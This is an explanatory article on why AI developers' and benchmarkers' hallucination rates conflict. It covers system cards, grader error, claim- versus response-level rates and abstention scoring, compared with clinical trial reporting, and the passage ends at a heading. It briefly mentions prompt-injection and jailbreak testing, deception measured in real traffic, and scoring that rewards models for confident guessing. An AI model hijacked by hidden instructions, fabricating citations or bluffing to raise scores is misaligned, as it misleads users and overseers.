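# Why AI developers' safety figures conflict, and what clinical trial reporting standards suggest

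## System cards and clinical trial reports

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published its new language model, GPT-6 Astra, with a document of test results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor. Six days later, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put the model's "hallucination rate" at about 50%, which does not contradict OpenAI's claim.

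### What a system card is

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to report its safety tests, capability tests and safeguards. Many cards have a section on hallucinations, roughly defined as false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. The format grew out of the "model card", which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short standard record to accompany a trained model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of developers' documentation, still uses that proposal as its baseline. It found major differences in scope and depth among documents from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections, while Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covered topics as specific as the model's own welfare. In a wider sample of 100 model cards, more than 90% covered the technical categories, but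 safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

Cards have also grown long. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 runs to 319 pages, and the analyst who reviewed it in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* admits to skipping parts. Even so, a card can devote very little space to hallucination. The GPT-6 Astra card covers it in two paragraphs and a chart. Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in its first month, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test.

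The developer writes the system card but may bring in outside testers for some of the evaluations. OpenAI, for example, had the security firm Gray Swan measure how easily instructions hidden in files and web pages could hijack Astra. The developer also writes a launch post, which is shorter and more promotional and has its own tables of scores. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, for these tables, each OpenAI research team calculates the metrics it oversees and passes them to a central team.

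The developer is also the first to act on the results, because it has to decide whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. An internal group of company leaders advises on the safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* explains that a large increase in capabilities led the company to decide against a general release and restrict the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

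California requires some of this reporting. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable class. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this satisfies the requirement. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the section exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The section does not require hallucination rates, so under it developers can choose whether and how to publish them. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar obligations, but developers there make their disclosures directly to regulators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California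 Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes.

System cards also matter to customers and investors. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Forlini writes that good scores help AI companies win customers and sometimes recruit engineers, and that confusion over them could leave customers and investors unsure which model is best for which task. The stakes are significant, as OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027. Yet developers promise buyers very little in a system card. Anthropic describes its *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum* as a document for "transparency and informational purposes", and leaves the permitted uses of the model to its usage policy and terms of service. Reuel, Chim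 and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation Cards* that poor reporting harms those who rely on the results for deployment decisions, regulatory assessments or scientific claims, not the people who build the tests.

### From a question to a published number

Most of the numbers in a system card come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so testers can give different models the same test. Getting from the questions to a percentage takes a series of choices. *Best Practice* (2026) covers most of them in a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

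The tester first needs questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark behind Artificial Analysis's figure. Its 6,000 questions are derived from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six domains. For its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI instead used three sets of prompts: typical fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, and difficult medical, legal and financial requests.

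The number of questions matters as well as their kind. If a model errs on 10% of 100 questions, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way; with 6,000 questions, it is under one point. Readers cannot always calculate this margin. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that the Astra card omits even the number of test items for one internal hallucination benchmark.

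The prompt is the exact text that the model receives, which can include more than the question. OpenAI discloses in a footnote to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that when it ran Astra on the programming test FrontierCode, it added an instruction to avoid needless test files and follow the conventions of the existing code. Testers often try several wordings before they settle on one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to do this on one portion of the questions and report results only from another portion. Otherwise they may choose a prompt that happens to suit those particular questions, which the Network counts among the most common and consequential mistakes in testing.

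The tester also chooses the settings, including reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers), temperature (how much randomness goes into its choice of words), the tools the model may use, and whether its safeguards are on. The right settings depend on what the tester wants to know. OpenAI ran the cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.5 Instant at a higher reasoning effort than customers get, because it wanted to find the most the model could do. Someone who wanted to know how the product behaves in ordinary use would have chosen the lower setting.

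A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, even with the temperature set to zero, so a careful tester asks each question several times and keeps a record of every answer.

A grader, which can be a person or a model, decides whether each response is correct, wrong, or gives no specific answer. For multiple-choice questions, a simple program is enough. For open-ended questions, the grader is now often another language model that follows written criteria. In the hallucination tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI used a language model with web access to look for factual errors.

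Graders make mistakes of their own, and these end up in the published rate. Suppose that 5% of a model's claims are false, and that the grader misses a fifth of the false claims and wrongly flags 2% of the true ones. The measured rate is then

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 5.9%,

which is close enough. But for a better model with only 1% of its claims false, the same grader gives 2.8%. The second model is five times as reliable and looks about twice as reliable. This is why the Network wants testers to compare an automated grader with human judgements on a representative sample. OpenAI mentions such a comparison for the bias test in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, but the text of the hallucination section has none.

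The choice of denominator can change an error rate a great deal. Suppose 100 responses contain 1,000 separate claims, and 30 of those claims, spread across 20 responses, are false. Then 3% of claims are false (the claim-level rate), while 20% of responses contain at least one false claim (the response-level rate). OpenAI reported both kinds of rate for GPT-5.5 Instant.

Last, the tester summarizes the results in one figure, often but not always a plain average. In one of its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it withstands every attack in a set number. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of working, there would be about a 14% chance that at least one of fifteen attacks worked, so the same model could have a reported failure rate of 1% or 14%.

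Some summaries also include a correction. On HealthBench Professional, a test of health answers for clinicians, Astra scored 68.2 out of 100 before adjustment. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 because long answers tend to get extra credit. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so it lost about 3.5 points, and OpenAI reports an adjusted score of 64.7. Readers can check this calculation because OpenAI published all the numbers in it. They can check much less when a developer gives only a phrase such as "substantially fewer", or a percentage without a margin of error.

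### How a randomised trial is planned and reported

Medicine has a longer history than AI of reporting test results as numbers that other people must trust. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments at random, so that the groups differ only by chance and in the treatment they receive. The sponsor is the company, institution or person responsible for starting, managing or financing the trial. For a new drug, this is usually the manufacturer.

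Before a trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks begins, the sponsor and investigators write a full plan, called the protocol. It sets out who may take part, what dose they get, what the comparison group gets, how long the follow-up lasts and how the statisticians will analyse the data. An ethics committee has to approve it. The protocol names a primary outcome, the one result that serves as the trial's main test, such as the share of patients who have a heart attack within three years. It also lists secondary outcomes, such as strokes, hospital stays or blood pressure, which may be informative but do not decide whether the trial succeeded.

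Choosing one main result in advance reduces the risk of a false success. By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. A trial that measures one outcome of a useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of a false success. With twenty independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a sponsor that could choose its main result afterwards could report that one. The choice of primary outcome also affects how many patients the trial needs, because detecting a difference in a rare event takes more patients than detecting one in a common event.

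The sponsor then enters the trial in a registry, a public database of trials such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States. The entry is shorter than the protocol, but it is dated and lists the trial's design and the outcomes to be measured. The trial then runs, often for years. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who is taking which treatment. When the follow-up ends, the statisticians compare the groups according to the plan.

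Clinical trial results go mainly to doctors and regulators. Doctors get a journal article of a few thousand words. The sponsor's employees may have helped write it, and many journals require it to include the items on a checklist called CONSORT. A company seeking approval for a drug sends the regulator full study reports running to thousands of pages, and the US Food and Drug Administration also receives data on individual patients, so its statisticians can redo the analysis. A trial leaves several records that outsiders can sometimes compare. *COMPare*, a project at Oxford's Bennett Institute, checked journal articles against protocols and registry entries for switched outcomes.

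Clinical trials are an apt comparison for AI because in both fields the party that profits from the product usually designs the test and writes the report. An AI developer chooses the questions, the settings and the grader, much as a drug company chooses the dose, the rival treatment and the outcome. Either can produce a flattering number without stating anything false, by making each reasonable-looking choice in its own favour, and may not notice that it is doing so. This is easier for the developer, which can rerun a benchmark within hours and without enrolling patients again. Its readers have less evidence than a regulator who has the patient data, and they seldom have a second result to compare. Reuel and colleagues assembled more than 100,000 published results on 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs.

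## What counts as a hallucination

Two hallucination rates for the same model may measure different things, even when they appear in the same document. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two rates for gpt-5-thinking. In the model's answers to typical ChatGPT requests, 4.5% of factual claims contained an error. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the model had to answer without the web, 40% of its answers were wrong.

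### Four meanings

Early research on hallucination dealt mostly with systems that summarize a document or turn a table of data into sentences. These systems always have a source, so researchers compared the output with it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard definition as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". *AI Hallucinations* (2024) lists many definitions from 2019 and 2020 that also describe text that departs from its input.

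Chatbots often answer questions with no document attached, and in those cases "hallucination" usually means a false statement about the world. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response".

A narrower definition counts only invented sources. The same paper mentions references to articles that do not exist, and lawyers who had to pay $5,000 after submitting invented legal cases they believed were real. Error rates can be far higher for citations than for claims in general. According to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong when it had no internet access, while OpenAI reported errors in 0.8% of its claims on LongFact, a test of long factual answers. These tests differ in more than their definitions, but either figure could appear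 in a headline as GPT-5's hallucination rate.

In its profile of generative AI risks, NIST prefers the word "confabulation" and notes an objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to machines. "Confabulation" covers false content that a system presents confidently, output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the system said earlier in the same context. A broad term works well for naming a risk, but a tester who published a "confabulation rate" would have to say which of these the rate included.

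Developers also decide for themselves which errors count as hallucinations. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, lists "fabricating facts or citations" as one kind of deception. OpenAI found deception of all kinds in 1.6% of real traffic for GPT-5.2 Thinking. An invented citation could therefore raise the deception rate, the hallucination rate or both.

### Hard cases

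Suppose a user gives a model a newspaper article from 2023 about a small town and asks for a short profile. According to the article, Anna Berg is the mayor and the railway station is 10 km from the centre. The model's profile includes these five sentences:

1. The town lies on a river. (This is true, but the article does not mention it.)
2. Anna Berg is the mayor. (She left office in 2025.)
3. The market probably dates from the 1950s. (The article has no date, and the market opened in 1971.)
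4. The station is close to the centre.
5. The town has 41,000 residents. (This is true, but the model cites a real census report that has no figure for the town.)

| Sentence | False about the world? | Unsupported by the article? | Invented source? | NIST's confabulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. True but missing from the source | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| 2. Outdated | Yes | No | No | Yes |
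| 3. Hedged guess | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear |
| 4. Vague | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| 5. Real citation that does not support the sentence | No | Yes | No | Probably |

The first sentence is the most common kind of trouble for tests of summaries. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had people label summaries by ten models, and gave them a special label, "benign", for additions that go beyond the passage but that a reader would accept or welcome. Another label, "questionable", was for cases on which people might disagree. The choice of labels changed both the rates and the ranking. With only "unwanted" hallucinations counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 49% and came fourth. With all three labels counted, its rate was 84% and it tied for seventh, largely because it made so many benign additions. (All the rates are high because the researchers deliberately chose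 difficult summaries.)

The verdict on the outdated sentence depends on what the grader can look up. A grader with only the article would pass it, while one with web access would mark it false. A grader using a fixed answer key last checked in 2023 would mark a model wrong for correctly naming Berg's successor.

*Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) would not count the hedged guess, because it restricts hallucinations to statements "presented without qualifying language". NIST's main definition also requires confidence, though a guess about something absent from the article might still count as divergence from the input. Exempting hedged statements lets a developer lower its hallucination rate by training the model to add "probably" more often. But if hedged statements count in full, a model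 that correctly hedges its uncertain answers scores no better than one that states them as fact.

Human judges also disagree about vague statements. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) describes a basketball report which said that a team's "frontcourt" did most of the damage. Some readers took the word to mean three players and others two, so they disagreed on whether the sentence was a hallucination. Reiter also asks whether a tourist attraction 10 km away is "close", which is the same problem as with the railway station.

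The last sentence is true and its source exists, but a reader who follows the citation won't find support for it. Norman and colleagues would count it as a hallucination, because they include statements that are "unverified", either because they have no citation or because the cited source is not enough to check the claim. Read literally, their definition also covers the uncited sentence about the river and most true sentences that chatbots write. Reiter would count anything that leads the reader to a false belief, even if it is literally true. His example is a match report that gives one player's points and then says that another player "added" 15, when the second player scored those 15 points for the other team.

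In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), Kees van Deemter examined existing classifications of hallucination and omission in systems that turn data into text, and proposed a synthesis based on logic. He concluded that all current thinking about hallucination still has limitations. Logic works well for the sentence about the river, which plainly does not follow from the article. It is less help with "close", because people have to agree on what a word means before they can say what follows from it.

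### Errors in the abstract

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) avoid having to decide such cases. They divide all plausible outputs into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E, without specifying what counts as an error. They then compare the task of producing a valid output with the task of judging whether a given output is valid.

For the second task, they mix valid outputs half and half with randomly chosen errors. The model "judges" an output valid if it gives that output a probability above a certain threshold. For a base model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training, they prove that

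error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V|/|E| is the number of valid outputs divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data, and they argue that ordinary training keeps it small. If both terms are close to zero, a model that misjudges 10% of the mixed outputs must make errors in at least about 20% of its own.

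This holds whether a hallucination is defined as a falsehood or as a statement with no basis in the training data. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no falsehoods, so a false statement cannot have its basis there. The proof helps explain why models make errors, but anyone publishing a rate still has to decide which responses count as errors. The proof also treats all errors alike. For an open-ended request such as a biography, Kalai and colleagues count a response with any falsehood as one error, but add that it would be natural to consider how many falsehoods it contains.

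### Claims and responses

OpenAI's GPT-5 card shows how much this choice of unit matters. With web browsing on, OpenAI tested four models on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The new models were gpt-5-main, which answers quickly, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons first. Their predecessors were GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI charted three numbers for each model.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
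|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The first two numbers for gpt-5-thinking are almost the same, which is odd. If 7.2 claims per response are correct and 4.5% of all claims are not, an average response has about 7.5 claims. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, the share of responses with at least one error would be

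1 − 0.955^7.5 ≈ 29%.

OpenAI's response-level rate is 4.8%, lower than its claim-level rate would suggest. The main reason is probably that the response-level rate includes only major errors, while the claim-level rate also includes minor ones. Errors may also cluster in a few bad responses, but clustering could hardly explain the whole gap. A hundred responses would contain about 34 incorrect claims, so fitting them all into five responses would take about seven in each, which is nearly every claim in a response of average length.

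Developers have good reasons to separate major errors from minor ones. Reiter points out that when a system summarizes a medical consultation, wrongly saying that the patient was vomiting is serious, but wrongly saying that the patient's wife was vomiting is much less so. He would sometimes prefer a system with more hallucinations if fewer of them did damage. But separating errors by severity requires another judgement, and OpenAI does not explain in the card's hallucination section how it distinguishes major errors from minor ones. Readers also cannot convert one rate into the other without knowing what share of errors are major and how the errors cluster.

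The two rates also give different sizes for the same improvement. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-main's claim-level rate is 26% lower than GPT-4o's, and that 44% fewer of its responses contain a major error. Both are correct. The chart also implies a 38% fall in incorrect claims per response, from about 1.01 for GPT-4o to about 0.63 for gpt-5-main. This is larger than the fall in the claim-level rate because gpt-5-main also makes fewer claims per response.

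According to the passage from OpenAI's launch post quoted in TechInformed's *OpenAI launches GPT-5*, GPT-5's responses are about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. The card supports this figure only for major errors, a restriction the post left out. OpenAI did not chart the share of responses with any error. If errors were independent, that share would be about 48% for gpt-5-main and 66% for GPT-4o, a reduction of only 27%. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, so this only illustrates how much omitting "major" could exaggerate the improvement.

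Later cards do not show the same gap. The GPT-5.2 card of December 2025 uses the same two units, again with "major" only at the response level. The website Aigazine gives these figures from it:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The response-level rate for gpt-5-thinking is now about six or seven times its claim-level rate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* describes claim-level rates as "far lower" because most responses contain many claims. In August, however, the model's two rates were nearly equal. Since then, its claim-level rate has fallen by about three quarters, while its response-level rate has risen by half.

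OpenAI does not explain this in the card's hallucination section. It does warn that figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those at launch. The prompts or the grader may also have changed, including how the grader divides a response into claims. For example, a grader could count "Anna Berg, a lawyer born in 1970, became mayor in 2019" as one claim or four. If only the year of birth is wrong, the claim-level rate is 100% with one claim and 25% with four, while the response-level rate is the same. If the grader began to split sentences more finely, every model's claim-level rate would fall even though the models had not changed.

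Descriptions of the improvement also varied. In the card, OpenAI calls GPT-5.2 Thinking "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors, while in the launch post it says responses with errors are 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. Aigazine reports a drop of 30 to 40% and calls it one of the biggest improvements in the GPT-5 line. By its own figures, errors fell 47% for claims and 34% for responses compared with GPT-5.1, but only 27% and 21% compared with GPT-5. The card also lists a "<1% hallucination rate" for GPT-5.2 Thinking in five fields, including law and finance, without specifying whether this is a share of claims or responses. It is probably the share of claims, since a major error in fewer than 1% of responses would be far better than the model's overall result.

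By May 2026, in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI had dropped "major" from the response-level rate, which now counts responses with any factual error. This definition is simpler and stricter, but readers cannot compare the new rate with the old ones, because OpenAI has changed the definition and also now uses harder prompts.

### Who decides that a claim is false

All these OpenAI figures depend on a grader that is a language model with web access. For GPT-5, OpenAI had people independently check claims the grader extracted, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time on whether a claim was factual. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

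That is somewhat reassuring, and OpenAI mentions no human check in the hallucination section for GPT-5.2. But 75% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the sampled claims people judged to be true. If it was 90%, a grader that called every claim true would agree with them 90% of the time. People also saw only the claims the grader picked out, so the check could not reveal errors in claims the grader missed.

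OpenAI describes a second procedure in more detail, which it used for LongFact and for FActScore, a test based on biographies. One instance of the model o3 lists the factual claims in a response. Another instance checks them on the web in batches of ten and marks each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI published the grading prompts. However, o3 was also one of the models under test, and OpenAI does not say in that section how it counted the "unsure" claims.

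Two years ago, FaithBench found that automated graders were poor at detecting hallucinations. Bao and colleagues, many of them at Vectara, a company that runs a hallucination leaderboard, collected 660 summaries by ten models. Eleven annotators marked the hallucinated passages, and the researchers compared a dozen automated detectors with the human labels. They used balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's accuracy on hallucinated summaries and on clean ones, so random guessing scores 50%. The best detector, based on GPT-4 Turbo, scored 58%.

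This was partly because the researchers favoured passages for which popular detectors had disagreed about most of the summaries, and whenever two detectors disagree, one of them must be wrong. They warn that their results hold only for such difficult cases. They also note that detectors were known to score below 80% on two other benchmarks, which is still poor for a tool meant to measure small error rates.

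The human annotators did not always agree with each other either. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.75 for clear cases but fell to 0.58 when they included questionable and benign ones. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, it was sometimes as low as 0. Some apparent grader error therefore comes from the same uncertainty about definitions, which a better grader cannot remove.

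Newer results are better, at least for narrower tasks. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and asks models to describe a person or thing and include three specific details. One automated check tests whether the response is about the right subject, and agrees with human judgement 79% of the time. Another tests the details and agrees 88% of the time. The second check is easier than what OpenAI's grader does, because the right answer is supplied and doesn't have to be found on the web. It also marks a detail as incorrect if the model leaves it out, which most people would call an omission.

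Grader errors matter more as models improve. If a grader wrongly flagged just 1% of true claims, those errors alone would exceed the 0.8% reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking. An overall agreement rate of 75% or 88% does not show whether a grader is accurate enough to avoid this, because it combines true claims wrongly flagged with false claims missed.

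## How declined questions are counted

When a model does not know an answer, it can guess or decline. Testers count declined questions differently, and this alone can give the same set of responses a hallucination rate of 26%, 33% or 54%.

### Five measures

A test might ask questions that each have one short correct answer, so that nobody has to split the responses into claims. The grader counts how many responses are correct (*c*), partly correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or abstentions (*a*). Developers and testers combine these counts in at least five ways.

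SimpleQA, for example, has 4,326 factual questions, including one about the years when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. In the results that Kalai and colleagues published in September 2025, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. These results have no category for partly correct answers, so *p* is zero.

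| Measure | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + i + a) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers over all questions | i / (c + p + i + a) | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers over attempts | i / (c + p + i) | 54% | 76% |
| Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 33% | 99% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini wins on accuracy by two points, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. It loses on the other four measures, but by very different margins.

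A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the share of attempts that are wrong. A company that plans to send a model every question its customers ask may care more about the share of all questions answered wrongly, because that is how often customers will see a false answer. Artificial Analysis's rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, so it describes what the model does when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues use "rate of hallucination" for wrong answers as a share of all questions. The rate for o4-mini is 75% by their definition and 99% by Artificial Analysis's.

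The measures can also rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and declines 10. Model B gets 20 right and 20 wrong, and declines 60. A is wrong in 24% of the answers it gives, and B in 50%. But Artificial Analysis's rate, which counts wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't get right, is 69% for A (22 of 32) and 25% for B (20 of 80). B's rate is lower because it declined most of the questions it didn't get right, although it got far fewer right than A.

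In the first AA-Omniscience results, which Jackson and colleagues published in 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and Grok 4 had one of 64%. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, compared with 39% for Grok 4. These figures imply that when either model gave an answer, it was wrong about half the time.

Even specialist writers misread the hallucination rate. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which under that definition would add up to 142% of the answers. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. These made up 46% of the questions, and the model answered 88% of them wrongly, or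 about 40% of all the questions. Subtracting that from 54% gives a net score of about 14, close to the 13 that the article reports.

### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall without documents, web access or other tools. Jackson and colleagues had an automated agent write the questions and then revise or discard the ambiguous ones. For example, it revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the test was hard enough.

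The instructions call for just the answer, but they encourage the model to decline by saying clearly that it doesn't know or needs more context, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". They don't specify how much better, so a model that is 60% sure has to judge whether that is sure enough to answer.

A grader model then compares each response with a reference answer. The 2025 version used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models Jackson and colleagues tried. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, v1.1, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and has 3,000 questions, so its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

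The line between the four grades is not always obvious. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Another question is about who first proposed a thought experiment involving fake barns. Under the 2025 grading instructions, a response that claims not to know but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet counts as declined, even though Ginet is right. A third question is about which version of a programming library introduced a feature. The reference answer is "1.5.0", and "1.5" is incorrect under the instructions, so it raises the hallucination rate as much as a completely invented answer would.

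### What the current figures mean

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is about 13% of the questions it attempted, or slightly less if some answers were partly correct. Artificial Analysis's formula, however, gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, because it divides the wrong answers by only the 21% of questions that Fable 5.2 did not answer correctly.

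Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8%. Judging by its name, it has 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On the leaderboard for the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the lowest, at 1%. A small model that knows very little can still have a very low rate if it declines nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to.

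The Gemini models are arguably more reliable, but they give fewer correct answers. Because the third-highest net score is 64 and they give so few wrong answers, neither can have an accuracy above about 66%. Whether they are better than Fable 5.2 depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) published fuller figures for Claude Fable 5.1 on the older version of the test. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, and its hallucination rate was 72.6%. It answered 23.8% of all questions wrongly, about a quarter of its attempts, so the hallucination rate does not mean that nearly three quarters of its answers were false.

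Its predecessor, Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it answered 22.0% of all questions wrongly. For every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones. The net score stayed at about 43, but the hallucination rate rose by nine points. More than a third of that rise came from the newer model's higher accuracy, which left fewer questions in the denominator. Even if Fable 5.1 had given no more wrong answers than Fable 5, its rate would have risen to 67%.

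A model's hallucination rate can even rise when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose a new version of model A gets five of its ten declined questions right and changes nothing else. It has 73 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 5 abstentions. Its accuracy and net score go up, and the share of its attempts that are wrong goes down slightly. But its hallucination rate rises from 69% to 81%.

This also affects the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Model A would earn 8.36 points before the improvement and 8.23 after it. A better model should not lose points, even though the loss is small and a model that learns more will usually also replace some wrong answers with right ones, which lowers its hallucination rate.

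Artificial Analysis' results are consistent with OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer factual errors, although the model's hallucination rate seemed to conflict with it. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a rate of 51% at the highest effort setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a four-point rise in accuracy. Converting the 51% into a share of attempts also requires the accuracy itself. Leaving partly correct answers aside, a model with this rate is wrong in 43% of its attempts if its accuracy is 40%, in 25% if its accuracy is 60%, and in 11% if its accuracy is 80%. In each case, the change from GPT-5.6 Sol means that wrong answers over all questions fell by roughly half.

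### Why guessing pays

Accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, so declining scores the same as a wrong answer and a guess can only help. If someone asks for a stranger's birthday, "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" has none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proves that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers.

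Most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined from four leaderboards, only WildBench gives any. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" might still score 3 or 4 out of 10, below a fair answer that contains hallucinations, which might score 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose data and training methods. A technique that replaces wrong guesses with abstentions, but also loses a few lucky guesses, therefore appears to make the model worse.

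The classic remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model that has a probability *q* of being right can expect

q − (1 − q)L

points from answering. This is above zero only if *q* is greater than

t = L / (1 + L).

With no penalty, the threshold *t* is zero and the model should always guess. The net score has a penalty of 1, so the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

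Which model is better can depend on *L*, the penalty for a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 26*L* and o4-mini would score 24 − 75*L*. The two scores are equal when *L* is about 0.04, so o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good.

Most comparisons are less one-sided. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, which subtracts one point for each incorrect answer, is slightly lower. With a penalty a little under one point, the newer model might have scored higher.

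The net score has its own weakness, because a model that declines every question scores zero, which in 2025 would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. No model did this, and a score of zero would rank lower now that the leading model scores 67. Jackson and colleagues suggested that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model would then raise its expected score by answering whenever it was more than 33% likely to be right, instead of 50%.

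### Telling the model the rules

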